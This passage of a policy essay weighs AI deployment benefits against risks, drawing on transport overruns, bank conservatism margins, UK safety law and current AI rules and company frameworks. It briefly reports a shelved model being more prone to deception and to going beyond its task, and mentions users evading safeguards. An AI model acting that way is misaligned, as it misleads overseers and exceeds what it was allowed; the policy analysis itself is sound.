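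The best-known data on such errors come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than planned. In 2005 they did the same for traffic on 210 projects. Suppose that a project's benefits are proportional to the number of people who use it. The average errors then imply roughly these break-even ratios:

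| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Actual use compared with forecast | Forecast ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 51% lower | 3.0 |
| Road | 20% | 9.5% higher | 1.1 |

A railway with a forecast ratio of 2 is high value for money in the British bands, but on these figures its costs would probably exceed its benefits. A road with a forecast ratio of 1.2 would probably be worth building. A single required ratio for all transport would be either too low for railways or too high for roads.

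Critics, notably the engineer Peter Love, reply that the overruns look large because Flyvbjerg measures them from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and planners often enlarge a project afterwards. That matters for assigning blame, but someone deciding whether to build still needs to correct the estimate available at the time, though a larger project may also bring larger benefits.

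Raising a project's cost estimate to what similar projects cost on average corrects for bias, but it isn't really a margin. With the corrected estimate, approving projects whose benefits exceed their costs gives the right answer. Flyvbjerg's recommendations to the UK transport department also included a margin. For rail, he found that a 40% uplift gives an even chance of staying within budget, and a 57% uplift gives an 80% chance. The higher figure helps a finance ministry that would struggle to find extra money later. But if the department also used it to decide which railways to build, it would reject some that are worth building.

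This reason applies to AI because the developer who estimates the harm usually wants to deploy. Flyvbjerg thinks promoters of transport projects often understate costs deliberately to win approval. If AI developers underestimated expected harm by as much as rail planners underestimate costs, the example system's expected harm would be 116 units and its net value would be −16.

Nobody has a comparable record for AI, but a regulator could start one. It could ask each developer to forecast countable outcomes, such as security incidents, successful attempts to bypass safeguards, and the number of users, then compare the forecasts with what happened six months later. A developer with a record of accurate forecasts would receive a smaller correction. For common harms, this would work about as well as it does for roads. For catastrophes, the regulator would have to assume that a developer who underestimates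 small incidents by a third also underestimates disasters by a third, which could be wrong in either direction.

### Banks' margin of conservatism

European banks that use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans must add a "margin of conservatism" to each estimate. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 ties the margin to the expected range of estimation errors, so worse data and methods mean a larger margin. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, banks first correct any bias to reach their best estimate, then add a margin for the remaining uncertainty from poor data, changes in lending or in the market, and ordinary statistical error.

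Suppose 1% of a bank's borrowers defaulted last year and the bank wants an estimate that is high enough with 90% confidence:

| Borrowers | Defaults | Standard error | Default rate with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.70 points | 1.90% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.22 points | 1.29% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.07 points | 1.09% |

(The regulation doesn't prescribe 90%. The table also assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, so the real errors are larger.)

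The margin always raises the estimated risk. This makes sense because overestimating and underestimating risk hurt different people. A bank that overestimates its risk gives up some profit, but one that underestimates it may hold too little capital to survive a bad year, and depositors or taxpayers may have to pay. The bank can still lend with the margin in place, but its shareholders have to put up more of the money.

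This is the most useful model for AI so far, because it separates bias from uncertainty and rewards better testing. If the example system's 0.8% has a standard error of 0.1 points, the same method gives a 0.93% chance of harm and a net value of +7. With a standard error of 0.2 points, the chance rises to 1.06%, the net value falls to −6 and the system fails.

This approach has two drawbacks. First, a margin proportional to the error ignores how good such systems generally are, so it can be too strict even for poorly tested ones, as the comparison with shrinkage showed. Second, regulators lack the data that banks have. Banks see thousands of defaults, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind that matters most. The regulator would need about 230 releases without such a catastrophe before it could conclude, with 90% confidence, that the chance per release is below 1%, and approve the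 example system. By then the early releases would provide little evidence about the latest models.

Without copying the statistical methods used in banking, a regulator could require more monitoring, slower rollout or more insurance where the evidence is poor, just as a bank with poor data has to hold more capital. Developers would still have a reason to improve the evidence, and the public would keep most of the benefits in the meantime.

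### Gross disproportion

British safety law has a margin that favours precautions, which began with *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a coal miner, had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to keep roadways secure unless it was not "reasonably practicable", and the National Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal sided with the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit the precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board hadn't shown this. Some roadways were more dangerous than others, so the cost of shoring up all of them didn't settle whether it should have secured this one.

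The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same "reasonably practicable" standard to nearly all British employers and put the burden of proof on them. The European Commission later argued in court that this wording gave workers too little protection, and lost in 2007.

Neither the courts nor the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, has fixed a number for "gross". The figures people use come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987. The nuclear inspectorate, forerunner of today's Office for Nuclear Regulation, suggested that a precaution to protect workers could cost up to three times its benefits before it became unreasonable. For the public, it suggested a factor of about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high.

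The Executive's guidance uses the example of a hypothetical chemical plant with a one-in-100,000 chance of an explosion each year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the chance of an explosion is about one in 4,000.

| Harm from an explosion | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
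| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £513 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

The total is about £9,300. Under the bare rule, the owner should spend up to that amount to eliminate the risk. With a factor of 10, the owner has to spend up to about £93,000.

Economists object that the owner then pays over £13 million for each death prevented, when the government's own figure is £1.3 million. The same £93,000 could prevent ten times as much harm if spent where the ordinary figure applies. The objection is good when a hospital or a state railway pays, because that money comes out of other services. It is weaker when a private company pays, since the company probably wouldn't have spent the savings on preventing deaths elsewhere.

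We can compare this with the margins on deployment by treating the refusal of an AI system as a precaution. Refusing the example system would avert 80 units of expected harm and give up 100 units of benefit. If a precaution is compulsory unless its cost exceeds twice its benefit, the developer must hold the system back, because the 100 units given up are less than 160, which is twice the harm averted. A gross disproportion factor of k is therefore the same as requiring benefits of at least k times the expected harm, and Saunders's factor of ten equals the highest of the Sizewell factors.

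British inspectors rarely use it that way. They generally take the mine or power station as given and ask what else the operator should do to make it safer. Applied to AI this way, the margin sacrifices less value. Suppose extra monitoring would halve the example system's chance of harm, saving 40 units, but would cost 50. Without a margin, the developer would skip the monitoring because it lowers net value from +20 to +10. With a factor of 2, the developer has to install it. The public then loses 10 units on average, compared with 20 if the regulator had refused the system, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.4%. If the required monitoring cost more than 60 units, deploying with it would be worse than not deploying at all, so both kinds of margin would keep the system from being deployed.

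The burden of proof may transfer to AI better than the factor does. The Coal Board lost because it couldn't show that it had weighed the cost of securing that roadway against the danger. An AI developer that omits a known safeguard could likewise be required to show that it weighed the safeguard's cost against the risk, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the safeguard was worth its cost.

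### Who bears the risk and who pays

The bare rule ignores who gains and who loses. The Flood Control Act counts benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", and economists usually defend this by saying that if the total gain is large enough, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though nothing requires them to. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who complain that the required analysis is of little use for many tax and benefit rules because it sets aside their distributional goals.

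The best reason for gross disproportion is that a mine owner profits from skipping a precaution while the miner bears the risk. The disproportion factor in effect gives harm to the miner several times the weight of cost to the owner. Because this reason doesn't depend on uncertainty in the risk estimate, the margin would be justified even if everyone knew the exact chance of a collapse.

For AI, the argument depends on who is harmed. Suppose 60 of the example system's 80 units of expected harm fall on people who get nothing from it, and the other 20 fall on its users. If harm to outsiders counts double, the total is 140 and the system fails. It fails at any weight above 1.33. If all the harm fell on users who understood the risk and chose to take it, there would be no reason to give it extra weight.

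How high the factor should be also depends on who bears the losses from caution. In *Edwards*, the mine's owner bore the cost. When a developer installs a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology, some of the loss falls on researchers who can't get honest questions answered, and perhaps on patients waiting for their results. Those patients have no more reason to accept a loss than the people the filter protects. A factor of 2 makes sense for 50 units of lost profit, but if patients lose the 50 units, applying that factor means counting harm to them as half as important as harm to anyone else. Most of the benefits of a refused system would have gone to its users, so the case for a high factor is weaker when the regulator refuses a system than when it requires the developer to spend money on a safeguard.

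Compensation is often better than a margin here. If the developer has to pay for all the harm the system does, outsiders no longer bear the loss, and the developer still has a reason to deploy when the benefits exceed the harm. This works for wrong tax advice and perhaps for a serious data breach. It can't work for the 10,000-unit harm if the damages exceed what the developer owns, or if the people entitled to the money are dead.

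### Arrow and Lind's case for neutrality

The main theoretical argument against adding a margin for risk comes from Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). They argued that a government should judge a public project by its expected value and ignore the spread of possible outcomes, even if every citizen dislikes risk. Their reason was that the gains and losses are shared among so many taxpayers that each one's share is tiny.

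For small gambles, the amount a person would pay to avoid the risk is proportional to the square of the possible loss. If n people share a project equally, each person's loss is 1/n as large, so each would pay 1/n² as much to avoid it. The total across all n people is therefore proportional to 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Suppose a project's result typically varies by $1 billion either way, and the people sharing it each consume $40,000 a year and have a risk aversion of 2 on the scale Jones uses. If a million people share the project, each would pay about $25 to avoid the risk, or $25 million in total. If a hundred million people share it, each would pay a quarter of a cent, or $250,000 in total, so the margin needed to cover the risk would be negligible.

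By this argument, a regulator shouldn't demand a margin merely because nobody knows how well a new shopping assistant or coding tool will perform. Some will do worse than expected and others better, and the public as a whole is well able to bear that variation.

Arrow and Lind's result depends on people being able to divide the loss, which they can't do in a catastrophe. A hundred million taxpayers can split a bill for $1 billion, but if an engineered disease puts everyone at risk, adding people doesn't make each person's risk any smaller. Anthony Fisher argued in 1973 that when everyone suffers the same environmental damage in full, the total cost of bearing the risk grows with the population instead of vanishing. Arrow and Lind also limited their claim to risks that the government actually spreads, so it doesn't cover a project that leaves one town with all the danger.

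The project's result also has to be independent of how well off people otherwise are. A failed dam costs taxpayers money in a year that is probably otherwise normal. An AI failure that brought down payment systems and power grids would hit people when they were already losing their incomes, and no one would be left unharmed to share the cost.

AI systems may also fail together. Suppose developers deploy a hundred systems like the example system. The expected total is +2,000 units whether or not their failures are connected. If they fail independently, the chance of five or more catastrophes, which would leave the public at least 40,000 units worse off, is about 0.13%. If they all share one hidden flaw, there is a 0.8% chance that all hundred fail and leave the public 990,000 units worse off. That outcome can easily be more than a hundred times as bad as a single failure, because the victims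 can't get the help that everyone else would provide after a single failure. A regulator who assesses each system separately would find an expected benefit of +20 units each time and miss this shared risk. The omission would do almost no harm if failures were independent, but when systems share a flaw, each approval increases the damage that flaw could cause, so the hundredth system should have to meet a stricter test than the first.

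## Margins in current AI rules and company policies

Developers of the most capable AI models now work under a European code of practice, American state laws and their own safety policies. The European code requires a safety margin between a model's estimated risk and the risk its developer accepts, rather than between benefit and risk. Anthropic weighs benefits against risks, but without a margin or any numbers.

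### The European Union's safety margin

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose what it calls systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A company can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the relevant part. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to divide systemic risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to include a safety margin in that decision. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and neither measure mentions benefits.

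The margin has to be "appropriate" and account for several sources of error. A model may become more capable after the tests. The tests may miss some of what it can do, and the signatory can look at how accurate similar assessments have been. Users may get around the safeguards, or someone may switch them off. Most of these sources of error are forms of model uncertainty.

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, though in some cases a company could calculate one. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets the limit discussed earlier of one answer in 20 restricted questions in its safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). A model that answered nine of 200 test questions would pass. But a model whose true rate is one in 20 would answer nine or fewer about 45% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 20, xAI could allow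 only four answers. If it also expected determined users to get twice as many answers as its testers, it could allow only one. All three cutoffs are consistent with the limit, and a signatory has to decide how cautious to be.

A signatory also sets the limit to which the margin applies. A company willing to accept a 0.8% chance of catastrophe can declare a limit of 1.6%, apply a safety margin of a factor of two, and deploy at 0.8%. The main check on this is Measure 7.2, which requires the company to explain to the EU's AI Office, in a report, why the risks are acceptable, what margins it used and what would invalidate its reasoning. The company can send this report through a secure channel, so the public may never see the margins.

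### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show that it complies with the EU AI Act in another way.

xAI's policy shows how little a signatory may have to specify in public. Its 2025 framework had the limit of one in 20 and no margin. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June, promises "a margin of security" and "appropriate safety margins", but gives no size for them and no longer includes the one-in-20 limit. An outsider could have checked the old promise by asking the model restricted questions and counting the answers. The new one is closer to the Code's wording and much harder to check.

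The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

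*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The safety margin has the same weakness, because if a developer reports that its tests miss little of what a model can do, the AI Office needs its own tests to check this.

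### State laws and Amodei's proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law, as quoted in xAI's 2025 framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

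If a unit is a million dollars, the example system's 10,000-unit harm is a loss of $10 billion, ten times the amount in the law. SB 53 would require a large developer to explain how it manages a danger of that size, but it doesn't specify what chance of catastrophe is too high or what benefits would justify it. The company decides that in its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores these documents on 65 criteria drawn from AI and other high-risk industries, notes that legislation increasingly uses them as a point of reference. A vague framework can therefore make the legal duty vague too.

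The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further, barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by the burden of avoiding it, much as the Court of Appeal did in *Edwards*, so a model's benefits could have counted in deciding whether it could be deployed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

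Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would give the US government much more power. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and the authority to block risky training. Amodei also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures involves weighing benefits against risks. The argument for the wait is the same as for delaying any irreversible step, and it depends on whether developers would learn enough in those weeks to change their minds.

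### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, contained a numerical margin. The company wanted to know that the next model would still be below a dangerous level of ability if it used six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It planned to repeat its full tests at every fourfold increase, so the sixfold margin was 1.5 times the interval between tests.

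In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer in its policy, and that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, which it thought posed little risk because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew. The new version of the policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further training would affect a model's abilities, though Anthropic still called a precise buffer an "aspirational goal".

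A sixfold increase in computing power is easy to measure, but it was hard to predict how much more dangerous that increase would make a model. A required ratio of benefit to risk could fail in the same way, since a regulator can write "ten times" into a rule even if no one can tell whether a system meets it. Anthropic responded to the difficulty by dropping the factor of six, though not knowing how fast the danger grows is also a reason for a larger buffer.

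### How Anthropic weighs benefits against risks

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, added benefits to the decision. The company now aims to ensure that, for the world at large, the benefits of its models "exceed their costs", which is the bare rule without a margin. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors, must also approve it.

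Anthropic published its first such decision in the February 2026 report. In a two-sentence verdict in section 6.3, it finds the risks low in every category it studied, adds that it may be speeding up AI development elsewhere in ways that are hard to analyse, and concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

The reasons are in the two sections before it. Section 6.1 considers whether faster AI development is good or bad. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, for example, but it may also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Anthropic doesn't try to decide which effects are larger. Section 6.2 describes what the company can do as a leading developer. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, show other developers that safety practices are affordable, and tell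 the public and governments what its models can do.

The evidence for these benefits consists of examples and a few counts. Over 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature and similar tools in the previous 28 days, and nonprofits could get discounts of 70 to 75%. When Anthropic chooses which threats to study, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying each harm's probability by its size, but it doesn't compare these estimates with the benefits.

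Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the benefits are 1.25 times or 50 times the expected harm. This matters little as long as the risks are tiny, but Anthropic expects its account of the benefits to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise, and it has since raised several of its risk ratings.

Most of the benefit that Anthropic claims comes from staying a leading company. This can legitimately count towards net value, for example if its safety research makes other companies' models less dangerous. But only the part that depends on a particular release should count in favour of that release. Suppose the company's position is worth 200 units to the world, and holding back a system worth −20 would reduce that value by 5%. Releasing the system would preserve 10 units, raising its net value to −10, so it should still fail. If Anthropic counted all 200 units, almost any release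 would pass.

In the risk report, Anthropic assesses its activities as a whole, so the report can't show that each release did more good than harm. It also has more than 70 pages on the four categories of risk but only about four on the benefits, whereas Saunders wanted developers to assess both with similar rigour. Outside review may not correct the imbalance, because Anthropic asks reviewers to cover topics such as the quality of its reasoning and ways to reduce risk, but not specifically the benefits.

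Anthropic's policy is stricter if the company has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition is a risk threshold, and the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Thresholds at other companies

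Most company policies rely on thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies and notes that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

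Google DeepMind sets thresholds meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a dangerous capability. Like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, they leave room for a model to improve between tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It lists no framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

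Meta bases its thresholds on the outcomes a model could lead to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found no other company it assessed that did this, but judged that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. A safety margin does little to fix that. If a limit is set at ten times the acceptable risk, a company that stays at half the limit still accepts five times the acceptable risk.

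xAI's 2025 framework allowed benefits to override a threshold. It accepted that for some releases the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" found by a benchmark. Its example was a model that could help hackers, released only to trusted parties because it would help defenders more. That is a sensible example, since the attacks that defenders prevent are a real benefit. But the clause worked in only one direction. Large benefits could excuse a bad test result, while a model with hardly any benefits didn't have to meet a stricter standard. Nor did the benefits have to exceed the risks by any particular amount. The clause is gone from the 2026 version.

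### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety and wouldn't be released (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described the decision as a delay. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

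These reasons concern only safety. A model can fail to meet a safety standard and still do more good than harm, so the refusal doesn't show that OpenAI expected the model to be harmful on balance.

The decision probably had little downside, though. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a month or two for an improvement on models they already had. Suppose the example system would be in use for two years, with its benefits and risks spread evenly over that time. Waiting two months for a safer version gives up about 1.7 of its 20 units of net value. The wait is worthwhile if the new version reduces the expected harm over the remaining 22 months by more than 1.7 units, or only about 2%. A strict standard is therefore easy to defend when the developer can fix the problem quickly, but much harder to defend if failing it keeps a whole class of systems off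 the market for years.

Jackson supports the decision but objects to a private company making it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. A company under more financial pressure could have lowered the standard.

### What a margin of benefit over risk would require

None of these rules requires developers to give a numerical estimate of a model's benefits, so a regulator who wanted to require a margin of benefit over risk would have to start collecting such estimates.

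Benefits are in some ways easier to estimate than catastrophic risk, because they appear soon after release and are common enough to measure. The amount customers pay is a rough minimum for what a system is worth to them. A developer could also give a new model to a random half of the people on a waiting list and compare how much work each half gets done. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 scientists shows that people use its tools, but such a comparison could show whether their research went faster. It would also help estimate what people would have done without the model, which is the hardest part. If most of the people still waiting used a rival's product, the benefit of the new model is small.

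Developers usually estimate both the benefits and the harms themselves, and errors in the two estimates multiply. If a developer overstates the benefits by half and understates the harm by a third, its ratio of benefit to harm comes out 2.25 times too high. A system with a true ratio of 0.9 would then appear to have a ratio of about 2 and pass a rule that requires benefits of twice the harm. Saunders's condition, that a developer should be confident it isn't making tenfold errors, has to cover the benefits as well, because overstating benefits and understating harm by a factor of 3.2 each would use up a tenfold margin.

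A regulator must also decide whose gains and losses to count, and national regulators may count only those of their own citizens. Suppose one country's citizens would receive 5 of the example system's 100 units of benefit and bear 8 of its 80 units of expected harm. That country's regulator would refuse the system, although the world as a whole would gain from it. The refusal might not protect the country. If the harm is an engineered pandemic that could start anywhere, the country would give up its 5 units of benefit and still bear nearly all of its 8 units of expected harm. A stricter margin would lead more countries to refuse, but they would still bear nearly all of their share of the risk unless the countries where the developer operates also refused.

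### How developers could game each form

Any margin gives developers a reason to make their figures look better. The example system fails a required difference of 50 and a required ratio of 2. The large system described earlier fails a 95% confidence requirement because its developer is 90% sure that its net value is positive. The table shows how each system could pass without becoming safer.

| Requirement | Original figures | What the developer changes | New figures |
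|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of at least 50 | 100 − 80 = +20 | Forecasts three times as much use | 300 − 240 = +60 |
| Ratio of at least 2 | 100/80 = 1.25 | Leaves out a type of harm that makes up half the risk | 100/40 = 2.5 |
| 95% confidence of net benefit | 90% | Persuades its assessors to halve the probability of the bad case | 95% |

Forecasting more use raises the difference between benefits and harms but leaves their ratio at 1.25, because both grow in proportion to use. A regulator can check the forecast against the actual number of users a few months later.

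Developers can more easily leave out a type of harm when rules define harm differently. xAI's 2026 framework follows the European code in covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no separate category for manipulation, so a developer could leave it out of a calculation for California while including it in one for the EU. A rule that requires a ratio needs a fixed list of harms, which someone must update as models gain new capabilities.

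The confidence level is the hardest of the three to police, because a change from 90% to 95% may reflect only a change of opinion. Anthropic's survey of its own staff, in which the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", shows how much the wording of a question can hide, even when no one intends to mislead. A regulator could choose the assessors and write the questions itself.

Bundling can get small systems past a required difference, and it can also get a harmful system past either a difference or a ratio. Suppose a developer has one system with benefits of 100 and an expected harm of 120, and another with benefits of 500 and an expected harm of 100. Together they have benefits of 600 and an expected harm of 220, which gives a difference of 380 and a ratio of 2.7. The pair passes, although the public would be 20 units better off with the second system alone. A rule that only requires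 benefits to exceed risks has the same weakness. The remedy is to assess each model separately, and again before any major expansion of access.

If nobody checks the estimates, a higher margin can lead to worse systems being deployed. Under a required benefit-to-harm ratio of 2, an honest developer whose system has a true ratio of 1.8 cannot deploy it, while a developer that exaggerates by a factor of 2.25 can deploy a system with a true ratio of 0.9. Raising the requirement to 4.5 would stop the second developer, unless it exaggerated more, but honest developers would then need benefits 4.5 times the harm. Money spent on checking estimates may therefore protect the public better than a larger margin.

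Developers can also avoid a margin that applies only to public releases by keeping a model in-house, even if they use it to help train its successor. The European code covers a company's internal use of its models as well as sales, and Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that the company runs only internally.
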